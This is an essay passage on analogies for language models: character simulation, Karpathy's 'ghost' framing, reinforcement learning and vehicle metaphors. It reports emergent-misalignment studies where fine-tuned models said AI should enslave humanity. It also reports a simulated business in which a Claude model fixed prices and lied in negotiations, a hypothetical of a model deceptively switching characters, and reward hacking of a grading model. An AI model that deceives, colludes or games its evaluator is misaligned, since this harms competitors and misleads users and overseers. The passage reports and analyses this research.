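In January 2026, Betley and colleagues published in Nature the most striking evidence that replies come from a character. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code.

According to Nature Asia's Japanese press notice, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 per cent of the time. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They chose the questions, so the 20 per cent is not an estimate of how often such a model would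 misbehave in everyday use. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's follow-up study, found that training on wrong answers in many other subjects has the same effect.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation based on character. They work at Anthropic and credit the general idea to janus, Shanahan and others. In their account, a base model can produce many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the assistant is, based on what sort of person would reply that way.

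A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the assistant can be only one of three characters, a helpful expert, a careless one or a malicious one, and the model initially gives the helpful expert nearly all the probability. The helpful expert would answer an ordinary coding request with insecure code 1 per cent of the time, the careless one 30 per cent and the malicious one 90 per cent. After each insecure answer, we multiply each character's probability by its chance of writing insecure code, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

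| Insecure answers seen | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 10% | 90% |

After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the unrelated questions. If fine-tuning only updated the probabilities of different characters, three examples would be enough for a very unlikely character to take over. A malicious character might behave well much of the time, but fine-tuning probably also doesn't follow such a simple formula. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as an update of probabilities.

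The calculation also correctly predicts what happens when the user explicitly asks for insecure code. A helpful expert would now write it too, and if all three characters would do so 90 per cent of the time, the probabilities in the table never change. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code with requests that asked for it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child, who learns to bully if adults praise bullying but learns to act if they praise the child for playing a bully in the school play.

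Betley and colleagues suggest that rewarding bad behaviour in one task reinforces the same type of behaviour in others, and Nature Asia notes that how it spreads remains unclear. This explanation doesn't require the model to be playing a character, but it does not easily explain another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, in which training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names are harmless, and the two answers are connected because someone living in the nineteenth century would give both.

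The effect is weaker and less consistent than the first reports might suggest. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports advice, making six models in all. Half of each training set was ordinary conversation. Only one of the six became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 ± 8 per cent. If training examples are evidence about a character, the ordinary conversations would be evidence for the helpful one, though they may also have simply diluted the bad advice.

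Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts where it will appear. The training therefore doesn't replace the assistant with one villain who answers everything in the same spirit, because the answers depend heavily on what the model was already inclined to say.

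### Characters inside the network

If post-training selects a character that the base model could already produce, the network should contain traces of that character that also appear when the model processes stories. The OpenAI researchers looked for these traces with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared models before and after training on bad advice. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", affected misalignment the most. Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment. In pretraining text, the feature activates on quotations from morally dubious characters.

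They also found that a little further training on harmless examples, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment. This is easier to explain if the model could still play the helpful character than if training on bad advice had erased it.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four models with public weights. Training on harmful examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web pages from a pretraining collection for ones that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

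Anthropic researchers have identified similar patterns, which they call persona vectors, for traits including "evil", flattery and a tendency to make things up. The same pattern changes regardless of whether the trait comes from training, the developer's instructions or examples in the conversation. Another study that Marks and colleagues describe found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the network's activity that orders characters from least to most like an assistant. Base models have this axis too, and it appears to represent helpful, professional people. When researchers pushed a post-trained model far enough from the assistant end, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI.

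These experiments show that certain patterns affect behaviour across many subjects, but calling a pattern a persona is still an interpretation. Marks and colleagues point out that this interpretation may be biased, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to recognise than ones that post-training created. Researchers may therefore be finding mainly the evidence that supports their theory.

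Some mistakes that developers are unlikely to have rewarded are also easier to explain if the model draws on human characters. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, reports that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to Anthropic staff itself, wearing a blazer and tie.

### Post-training and the simulator

Janus's argument that a model has no aims relied on the model never acting during pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and is rewarded for the result, so the argument no longer rules out a model that steers towards a result. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned to play Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without any human games. Those networks pursued victory with no character to imitate. More reinforcement learning leaves more room for a language model to pursue goals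 in a similar way. However, Marks and colleagues have not noticed their theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when developers expanded this training considerably.

Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about base models, and they said it was unclear how well the analogy would apply after fine-tuning. An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows why. They wrote a message in which a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a simple probability problem if a coin lands heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured whichever side led to the task the assistant prefers, while its base model gave each side about an even chance.

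A neutral simulator should treat the coin as an ordinary coin. The result might mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, as in the second reading of the shoggoth drawing, or that the assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. Other evidence suggests that much of the simulator remains. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as if they came from a file of computer code instead of writing a poem.

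Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which every character is honest but the model switches between them deceptively. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for answering questions well but denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a lying Alice, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, but the user would still be misled, and a study of each character's honesty would not detect this.

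### Whether a text predictor can simulate

Another objection is that a simulator needs a model of causes. A falling barometer often comes before a storm, so a program that has learned only which events go together will predict a storm when the needle drops. But if a child pushes the needle down with a finger, the chance of a storm stays the same. In symbols,

p(storm | the needle is low) > p(storm | someone pushes the needle down)

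A proper weather simulator gets both cases right because it calculates what the air does. A language model would probably also get this example right, because people have written a lot about barometers, so the objection matters more for situations that nobody has described.

Janus raised part of this problem in the original essay. A short text leaves out most of what led its author to choose the next word, and several rules may fit the training text equally well but give different predictions for new cases. The network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law is an example.

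The simulator analogy avoids this objection if it means only that sampling extends a text by a learned rule, whether or not the network contains a working model of the world. But that is a much weaker claim than the word "simulator" suggests. Engineers trust a flood simulator on a new river because it represents how water behaves. The weaker claim gives no similar reason to trust what a simulated doctor says about a new disease.

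### A shared fiction

In a chat, the user writes part of the text and the model continues all of it, so the chat can be seen as a story they write together, with the assistant as one of its characters. This view fits the observation that emotional conversations can make a model drift from its usual character.

It also suggests that the plot could cause problems even if the character means well. Marks and colleagues give the example of *Breaking Bad*, a television series about a teacher who becomes a drug dealer. A model might similarly produce a sincerely helpful assistant in a story that is heading towards the assistant's corruption. The assistant's intentions wouldn't reveal this, because characters don't know how their stories end.

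The comparison with fiction works best when the user knows that the conversation is fiction. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine isn't playing along with a story and needs a true answer. Shanahan and colleagues worry that users who come to believe a chatbot has human feelings are open to emotional manipulation. For those users, the conversation is more like a deception than a novel, even if nobody intended to deceive them.

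### When the character can act

Shanahan and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that a chatbot's apparent wish to survive is only role-play, but warned against taking much comfort from it. An actor who plays a poisoner uses a harmless liquid, but an agent has real tools, and the emails it sends and payments it makes have the same effect whatever character it is playing. They noted that someone tricked into sending money to a real bank account would gain little from learning that the agent was only playing a part. They also cited evidence that some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

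Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximise profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. With real competitors, this would have been real price-fixing, even if the model could be described as playing a ruthless trader.

The analogy is more useful for deciding what to do about such behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues feared that models would imitate the murderous computers of films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When Marks and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 continue a sentence about its secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues that supports the idea. Models pretrained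 on more descriptions of harmful AI behaved worse after post-training, and models pretrained on more descriptions of good AI behaved better.

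## The model as a ghost of human text

Andrej Karpathy calls language models ghosts because developers build them from text people have left behind. He settled on the word in October 2025, in a reply to Richard Sutton. Sutton had argued that imitating people's writing is the wrong route to intelligence, and that a machine should learn from its own experience, as animals do.

### Sutton's objection

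Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods able to use more computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. Many developers of language models read the essay as support for their work, since their models improve with more computing power. Sutton was less sure that it supports them in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*.

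Sutton objects to what the training data contain. A child who pushes a cup off a table sees what happens to it, but a network in pretraining is trained on what somebody wrote about a cup. The network's predictions don't change the text that follows: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them," he said. He thinks such a network learns what a person would say, not what would happen. He also thinks it has no goal, and that without one, no remark is better than another.

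Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute what follows from its assumptions, whereas it has to find out how the physical world behaves. He is right that pretraining never lets a network act. But a network can still learn about what the text describes, as the Othello network did when it learned a usable representation of the board from lists of moves.

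Sutton also argued that no animal learns by supervised learning, in which training supplies the correct output for every example, as pretraining supplies the next token. Patel replied that children copy adults. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and make it safe to eat, so people have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed about the seals but called such knowledge a small addition to trial and error. He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

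Sutton gave a better example in 2026, on the venture capital firm Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. A pupil who is taught that the capital of France is Paris hears the right answer, but nobody tells her which muscles to move to say it. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, added that if he copied Sutton's movements exactly, he would make a different sound, because his mouth is a different shape. So even a child who imitates has to discover the right movements herself. A language model skips that step, because it reads and writes the same tokens. This is a real difference from animals, but it's hard to see why it should make a model worse at writing.

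### The newborn zebra

Karpathy (2025) concedes much of this in *Animals vs Ghosts*. People write the pretraining text, choose the examples for post-training and design the tasks for reinforcement learning. Nobody has a single algorithm that could learn everything on its own by interacting with the world.

Karpathy then asks whether such an algorithm exists. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is some evidence that it does. It mastered Go without studying any human games, and beat an earlier program that had first learned from them. But Go is a small, closed world with fixed rules, and he doesn't see how to set up everyday life the same way.

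He thinks people misread the other piece of evidence, which is animals. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It wouldn't get far if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program starts with random actions. Its brain must have most of the skill at birth, encoded in its DNA by evolution. He argues that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that much of the rest is a small adjustment to abilities they already have.

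Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network on text from the internet. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a useful starting point before reinforcement learning begins. He had earlier tried reinforcement learning without that starting point. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he describes an early OpenAI project in which an agent was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and hardly ever earned a reward.

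Suppose a reward depends on typing one particular ten-character command on a keyboard with 30 keys. Random typing would take 30¹⁰ attempts on average, or about 590 trillion. A pretrained network that types the command correctly once in a hundred attempts gives the training algorithm a correct attempt to reinforce almost immediately.

Karpathy compares language models to ghosts. Evolution shaped animals to survive, while pretraining shapes a network to imitate documents, and he expects such different processes to produce different kinds of intelligence. He calls a language model a "statistical distillation of humanity's documents" with a little added. He thinks further training might make these ghosts more like animals or less like them.

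The zebra is good evidence that animals don't start from nothing, but zebras are unusually capable at birth, and a human baby takes about a year to walk. As evidence for learning, Javed cites people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. They surely inherited a brain able to adapt, but evolution probably didn't prepare them for that particular way of walking.

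Sutton and Javed have since made clear that they care more about whether a model keeps learning than about whether it has a good starting point. Javed accepts pretraining and post-training and objects only that learning stops afterward. The obvious remedy is to adjust the weights after every conversation, but this tends to destroy what the network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed mentions a code-completion model from the company Cursor that does keep learning, but from large batches of many users' data, so no single user can teach it anything. Sutton says the right algorithm can prevent catastrophic forgetting. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to prove it, and expect the work to take a couple of years.

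### Whether evolution supplies knowledge

Patel pointed out a weakness in the comparison between pretraining and evolution. A trained model's weights are equivalent to a whole adult brain, and a fertilised egg contains nothing like that. He estimated that human DNA holds three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in the brain. Evolution therefore seems to supply a method of learning, which people use to acquire knowledge during life, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself.

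Patel's figure for the genome is too high, which favors the other side of the argument. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits and the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so DNA has room for about one bit per 17,000 connections, even if it described nothing else in the body.

Karpathy accepted the point about DNA and answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds general procedures for using whatever is in the context window. Researchers call this second ability in-context learning. If a prompt contains several pairs of numbers that lie on a line, followed by a new first number, a suitably trained network can work out the missing second number without any change to its weights. He recalled a study suggesting that such a network may run something like a small training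 process internally, though he stressed that nobody knows how in-context learning works in general.

In-context learning is the part of pretraining that resembles evolution as Patel described it, but the stored facts don't fit that comparison. Karpathy would like to get rid of most of them because he suspects that they make models too dependent on what they have read and worse at unfamiliar tasks. People remember text badly, which he thinks forces them to look for patterns. He wants to isolate a "cognitive core" that can reason but has to look things up. He guesses that a billion weights might be enough, which was more than Patel expected.

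If Karpathy is right, the ghost comparison describes a temporary state of the technology. A cognitive core that no longer stored the documents it was trained on would still get its habits of thought from them, but it would retain much less of what people wrote. It may also be difficult to separate habits of thought from knowledge. For example, a procedure for diagnosing an illness is hard to use, or even to state, without knowing any diseases.

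### From people spirits to ghosts

Karpathy had used a similar image before Sutton's interview, in his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, where he described language models as "people spirits", or "stochastic simulations of people". This description was close to the simulator analogy and stressed the models' likeness to human beings. He said that a model trained on human text acquires a human-like psychology, with some odd features. He compared its memory to that of the character in *Rain Man* who can recite a phone book, and said it makes mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

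He also compared the model to a new colleague who never gets to know the organisation. A person goes home, sleeps and gradually builds up expertise, while a model's weights stay fixed and its context window empties. The main characters in the films *Memento* and *50 First Dates* lose their recent memories in a similar way.

By November the emphasis had moved from psychology to the pressures that produce it. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy writes that danger, reproduction, life in groups and other pressures left animals with fear, curiosity and a desire for status. He describes the pressures on a language model as less "survival of tribe in the jungle" and more "solve the problem / get the upvote". Pretraining rewards the model for imitating any kind of text, reinforcement learning for scoring well on tasks, and commercial testing for pleasing the average user.

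This version predicts that a model will flatter people and try to guess which answers a test rewards. It also predicts uneven abilities, because training doesn't penalize a model for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" unless someone has included letter counting in it. Karpathy contrasts this with animals, for which he says failure at any task means death. That is an exaggeration, since animals survive despite being unable to do many things, including count letters. But the general point, that a model is good at what its developers selected for, has held up.

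In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) keeps the ghost analogy but makes it less human. He calls models "jagged, alien tools" and describes them as simulations of human artefacts, whereas a year earlier he had described them as simulations of people. (He had a language model write the summary from the recording of his talk and his earlier posts, so the exact words may not be his.) His new example of jaggedness is a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some leading models recommended walking, as most written advice about such a short distance probably would, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

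He changed his mind more about what the ghosts can do than about what they are. In the October interview, he said agents "just don't work" as replacements for an employee and that making them work would take about a decade. In the 2026 talk, he said coding agents had become so reliable since December 2025 that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one.

According to *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, jc-aiwiki's notes on that talk, he also said that yelling at a model makes it work neither better nor worse, because it isn't an animal. But his own analogy suggests that yelling could make a difference. Although a model doesn't fear being shouted at, it has learned from a lot of text in which people answer angry messages differently from polite ones, and emotional conversations can make an assistant drift from its usual character. Lacking a drive doesn't rule out the behaviour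 that usually goes with it. For example, Bing's chatbot could talk about its own survival even though evolution hadn't given it a drive to survive.

Marginal Revolution's *Andrej and Dwarkesh as philosophy* (2025) describes the October interview as probably the year's best "piece of philosophy". Karpathy is more modest, admitting that the distinction may be "a little bit of philosophizing", according to another set of notes, cussid-huaz's *Animals vs Ghosts*.

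### What the ghost corresponds to

A language model resembles a ghost in three ways. A ghost is what remains of people, and a base model gets its abilities from what people wrote. A ghost has no body, and pretraining involves no hunger, injury or movement. People summon a ghost for an occasion, and a model starts each conversation from the same weights. In Karpathy's words, it "boots up from fixed weights, processes tokens and then dies".

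The first match, which concerns the base model, is the most informative because it explains both the range of a model's knowledge and its human manner. The lack of a body is a weaker match. Developers now also train models on images and sound, and an agent can receive the results of its actions, although it still has none of an animal's needs. Summoning describes a model with an empty context window, but a product may add notes from earlier conversations, so it can use a person's name months later even though the model's weights store nothing about that person.

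The ghost analogy is most literal for Mr. Chatterbox, a small language model that Trip Venturella trained from scratch in 2026 on out-of-copyright Victorian text. None of that text was published after 1899, and everyone who wrote it is dead. Most of the people who wrote an ordinary chatbot's training text are still alive, since the web is only a few decades old, so "ghost" is strictly the wrong word for what is left of them in the weights.

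A model trained on Victorian books also makes it easier to see whose writing the ghost is made from. Those books contain what authors and publishers thought worth printing, and servants, miners and the inhabitants of British colonies appear in them mainly as other people described them. The model can produce a housemaid's speech, but it will largely reflect a novelist's idea of a housemaid. Modern models have the same limitation when they imitate people who seldom write online, though it is harder to notice when the prose sounds like our own.

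Mr. Chatterbox is poor at answering questions, as one would expect of a small model trained on a small collection of old books. This suggests that the quantity of text matters a great deal. A network needs far less text to pick up a period's phrasing than to pick up its knowledge.

### When training stops imitating

Reinforcement learning is a problem for the ghost analogy because it can reward text that no person wrote. Karpathy also thinks it is a wasteful way to learn. When an attempt reaches the right answer, training makes every token in it more likely, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", since a long attempt yields only one bit of information, whether it succeeded. A person would look back and decide which steps had helped.

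The method can also produce text very unlike human writing. Karpathy recalls a project that used a second language model to mark the answers. The scores suddenly became perfect, but when people read the answers, they found solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The model had learned to write this because the marking model happened to give it full marks, not from documents on the internet.

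The best-known experiment on useful abilities produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a base model without the usual worked examples. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and a program rewarded it for correct answers and for following a required layout. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. Its solutions became longer, and it began to check its earlier steps. It also mixed languages within a solution, which people rarely do.

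In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy writes that models trained in this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning. "Spontaneously" could mislead, because although DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no worked examples in post-training, its base model was trained on a huge amount of human text, which certainly included people checking their work. The ghost analogy therefore still fits R1-Zero, even though it also learned through practice, unlike AlphaZero, which was trained without any human games.

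Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether the practice adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In an invented example with two problems, the base model solves the easier one 30 per cent of the time and the harder one 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the harder one. The table gives the average chance of solving a problem at least once.

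| Attempts at each problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The training had mostly made the models more likely to use lines of reasoning they could already find, and had stopped them from finding some others. Training on a stronger model's solutions, however, let them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

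Lucky guesses could explain part of the result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems, and found at least one with sound reasoning for most of those problems. Guessing can't explain programs that pass a set of tests either.

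Later in 2025, a team at Nvidia answered in *ProRL* that the usual training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it then solved some kinds of puzzle that its base model had failed at however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to come from the training methods they tested, and probably not from reinforcement learning in general.

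Long tasks also blur the distinction between new abilities and more reliable ones. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, too rarely to count as an ability. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99 per cent, as in the earlier example of an agent, the model completes the task in more than a third of its attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but the trained model can in practice do a task that the base model couldn't.

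The results of 2026 show that finished models can go beyond their sources, but not which stage of training made that possible. For example, the model that proved Erdős Problem #1196 had no human solution to imitate, but it had been through every stage. Karpathy's 2026 summary gives a rough rule that a model is strongest where a program can check the answers and where developers have concentrated their training, data and money. This rule has little to do with the ghost analogy. For mathematics and code, knowing which tasks a model has practised may now be more useful than knowing which texts it was trained on, while the ghost analogy remains a better guide to its prose and opinions.

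### What "ghost" wrongly suggests

A ghost in a story is usually what remains of one person, and it keeps that person's memories and grudges. A language model draws on the writing of millions of people who disagreed with one another, and on the work of the raters and engineers who then decided which voice it should use. The opinions it gives therefore don't come from any single author.

An agent with access to a bank account or a company's files can do a lot of damage without a body. Ghosts are also supposed to be unable to move objects, so someone who takes that part of the comparison seriously may worry too little about which tools a model can use.

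The word "ghost" also suggests a conscious spirit that survived death or came from elsewhere, and "summoning" strengthens that misleading suggestion. Karpathy doesn't mean this. When someone complained that ghosts are frightening, he answered with Casper, the friendly ghost of children's cartoons. But his own wording is sometimes careless too. In *The space of minds*, he writes that a model "deeply craves an upvote", a few lines after explaining that it lacks an animal's drives. He is describing a tendency that training has reinforced, and he gives no evidence of a craving.

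### Imitating one dead person

Some people have tried to make a ghost in the ordinary sense, that of a dead person. After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on thousands of his text messages. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used the website Project December to talk to an imitation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. He supplied a short description of her and a few sample messages, and GPT-3 wrote the replies.

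The two methods store information about the dead person in different places. Kuyda's chatbot learned from Mazurenko's own words, while Barbeau's used GPT-3 with its weights unchanged and everything specific to Pereira in the context window. The rest came from the model's general knowledge of how people write, so one could describe it as a ghost of everyone whose text it had learned from, imitating one woman.

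Even a large personal archive is small compared with a language model's training data. If a woman leaves 10,000 messages of 15 tokens each, they total 150,000 tokens, a hundred-millionth of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. An imitation of her may get her jokes and spelling right, because those appear in the messages. But if her daughter asks it whether to take a job abroad, the messages may contain nothing relevant, and the model will then answer with what people in general tend to say, in her mother's style. In this respect an imitation of an individual is more misleading than an ordinary chatbot, because the accurate style makes the invented advice more believable.

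Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker call such systems "generative ghosts" and distinguish those that speak as the dead person from those that speak about that person. A system of the second kind could answer the daughter by quoting what her mother wrote about leaving home and noting that her mother never wrote about this job. The answer would be less moving, but the daughter would know which words were her mother's.

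The company that runs the service also controls the imitation. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, who study the ethics of these services at Cambridge, imagine a woman who uploads her late grandmother's messages to an app. When the free trial of the premium version ends, the imitation starts recommending a food delivery company. The app's owner has changed the instructions but not the weights or the messages, and neither the grandmother nor her granddaughter agreed to the change.

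Companies sometimes sell imitations of people as "digital twins", a term from engineering. The digital twin of a jet engine is a computer model that receives measurements from that engine. If the engine wears faster than the model predicted, engineers use the measurements to correct the model. The US National Academies' 2023 definition requires this updating from the physical counterpart. Critics can fairly object that a text imitation of a living person seldom has anything comparable, and that an imitation of a dead person can't have it, because nobody can find out what that person would have said.

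## Bicycle, e-bike and car comparisons: effects on the user

People who compare a language model to a vehicle usually want to describe its effects on the user, and say little about how the model works. Bicycles, e-bikes and cars all carry people further than they could walk, but they differ in how much of the work the traveller does, whether that makes the traveller stronger or weaker, and how much the trip harms other people. Researchers have measured several of these effects for language models in schools and software companies, so we can check which vehicle a language model most resembles.

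### The condor and the bicycle

The bicycle comparison goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Jobs. Persuasion's *What the Inuit Know and AI Doesn't* describes how he explained the purpose of a personal computer in 1981. He had read a Scientific American article on how efficiently different species travel. In his telling, the condor came first and humans about a third of the way down, but when someone tested a person on a bicycle, the cyclist easily beat the condor. Jobs took this to show that people can make a tool that will "amplify an inherent ability". Left Field Bikes' *Man Versus Condor Versus Bike* quotes a later version, in which he called the computer "a bicycle for our minds".

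According to S. S. Wilson's *Bicycle Technology* (1973), a person uses about 0.75 calories to move each gram of body weight one kilometre on foot, and about 0.15 on a bicycle. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 52.5 kilocalories per kilometre walking and 10.5 cycling. The cyclist ranked first among all the animals and machines on Wilson's chart. His discussion compares the walker with a horse, a salmon and a jet, but doesn't mention a condor. A recent update of the chart, Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler*, makes a weaker claim, that cyclists are among the most efficient travellers on land.

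A bicycle reduces the energy its rider wastes, without adding any power. Muscles use energy whenever they are tense, even if nothing moves, so a walker uses energy to hold up her body as well as to lift it at every step and keep stopping and starting her legs. A cyclist sits down and turns the pedals at a steady speed. A language model differs from a bicycle because a data centre supplies much of the power.

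The writer Audrey Watters questions the purpose of the slogan in *Derailleur of the Mind*. Apple presented its computers as tools for personal creativity, unlike IBM's business machines, but she points out that efficiency was still the goal. In his earliest comparisons, Jobs promised that the new personal computers would do as much for individuals as big computers had done for corporations. Watters thinks the new computers brought "the ideology of optimization from the job into the home".

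The energy figures don't support either side of that argument. In *Energy And Equity* (1978), the social critic Ivan Illich cited the same 0.15 calories to show how efficient the bicycle is. He added, as a separate advantage, that bicycles are cheap to buy and need much cheaper roads than fast vehicles do. S. S. Wilson ended his article by calling for cycleways and less reliance on cars.

### Motors

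Willison (2023) proposed "electric bicycles for the mind" as an analogy for generative AI. An e-bike speeds up what its rider can already do, takes some learning, is dangerous when used carelessly, and seems like cheating to some people. He also offered a more cynical version, the electric scooter, which companies rushed to market and dumped all over cities.

Greg Wilson, a software engineer and educator, looked at the effect on people other than the user. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *If a computer is a bicycle for the mind*, he accepts that language models, like e-bikes, let many people tackle hills they couldn't before. But he calls e-bikes a menace to pedestrians and ordinary cyclists, worse for the environment than what they replace, and another way for companies to hollow out local businesses. Neighbourhood restaurants know that cheap delivery services are slowly killing them,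 but they would close sooner if they refused to take part. A programmer who would rather not use AI may face the same choice once her colleagues use it.

Whether an e-bike is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Josh Brake, who teaches at Harvey Mudd College, sold a car and bought a cargo e-bike, and he notes that trading in his road bike would have been a very different decision. The same is true of a language model. Someone who uses one instead of hiring a translator loses no practice, but a student of French who uses one for translation exercises does.

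Brake borrows media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that a technology that extends one human ability also cuts something off. What an e-bike cuts off depends on its controls. A throttle lets the motor do all the work, while pedal assist adds power in proportion to how hard or fast the rider is pedalling. Brake thinks AI tools, especially in education, should keep the connection between effort and result that pedal assist provides. Littlejohn sets a similar standard in *A Mobility Scooter for the Mind?*, which describes a bicycle as raising a person's output and competence at the same time.

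Clémentine Fourrier, in *If LLMs are cars, do we want a "car-centric" internet?*, prefers to compare LLMs to cars. Drivers need a licence, whereas people pick up AI as they would a bike, by trying it and mostly hurting only themselves when they crash. In her analogy, driving two streets instead of walking weakens the legs. Cars also make distances feel trivial, so people fit more trips into a day and end up more tired.

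Her largest claim is that the web is changing as cities did when planners rebuilt them around the car and made walking harder. Search engines are turning into answer engines, and some people want websites to serve AI agents first. She doesn't think this is inevitable. Danish planners also expected to build for cars, but the oil crisis of the 1970s and public protests changed their course, and Copenhagen now has about 400 kilometres of cycle paths.

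Ted Chiang compares ChatGPT to a forklift. *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, from the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, quotes him telling university students to think of themselves as athletes who don't yet know which sport they will play. Essays are their strength training, and using ChatGPT to write them "is like bringing a forklift into the weight room". The forklift can lift the weights, but students lift them to get stronger. A forklift is the right machine in a warehouse, where the goods need to be moved, so the comparison applies only to work that people do to build their own skills.

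Together, these comparisons make different predictions about a user's ability and about other people:

| Vehicle | What the user still does | User's own ability | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | Supplies all the power | Grows | Little affected |
| E-bike with pedal assist | Supplies some of the power | Grows, perhaps more slowly | At some risk on shared paths |
| E-bike on throttle | Steers | Doesn't grow | At some risk on shared paths |
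| Car | Steers | Shrinks from lack of use | At risk, and living among roads built for cars |
| Forklift in the weight room | Steers | Doesn't grow | Little affected |

### Whether users get fitter

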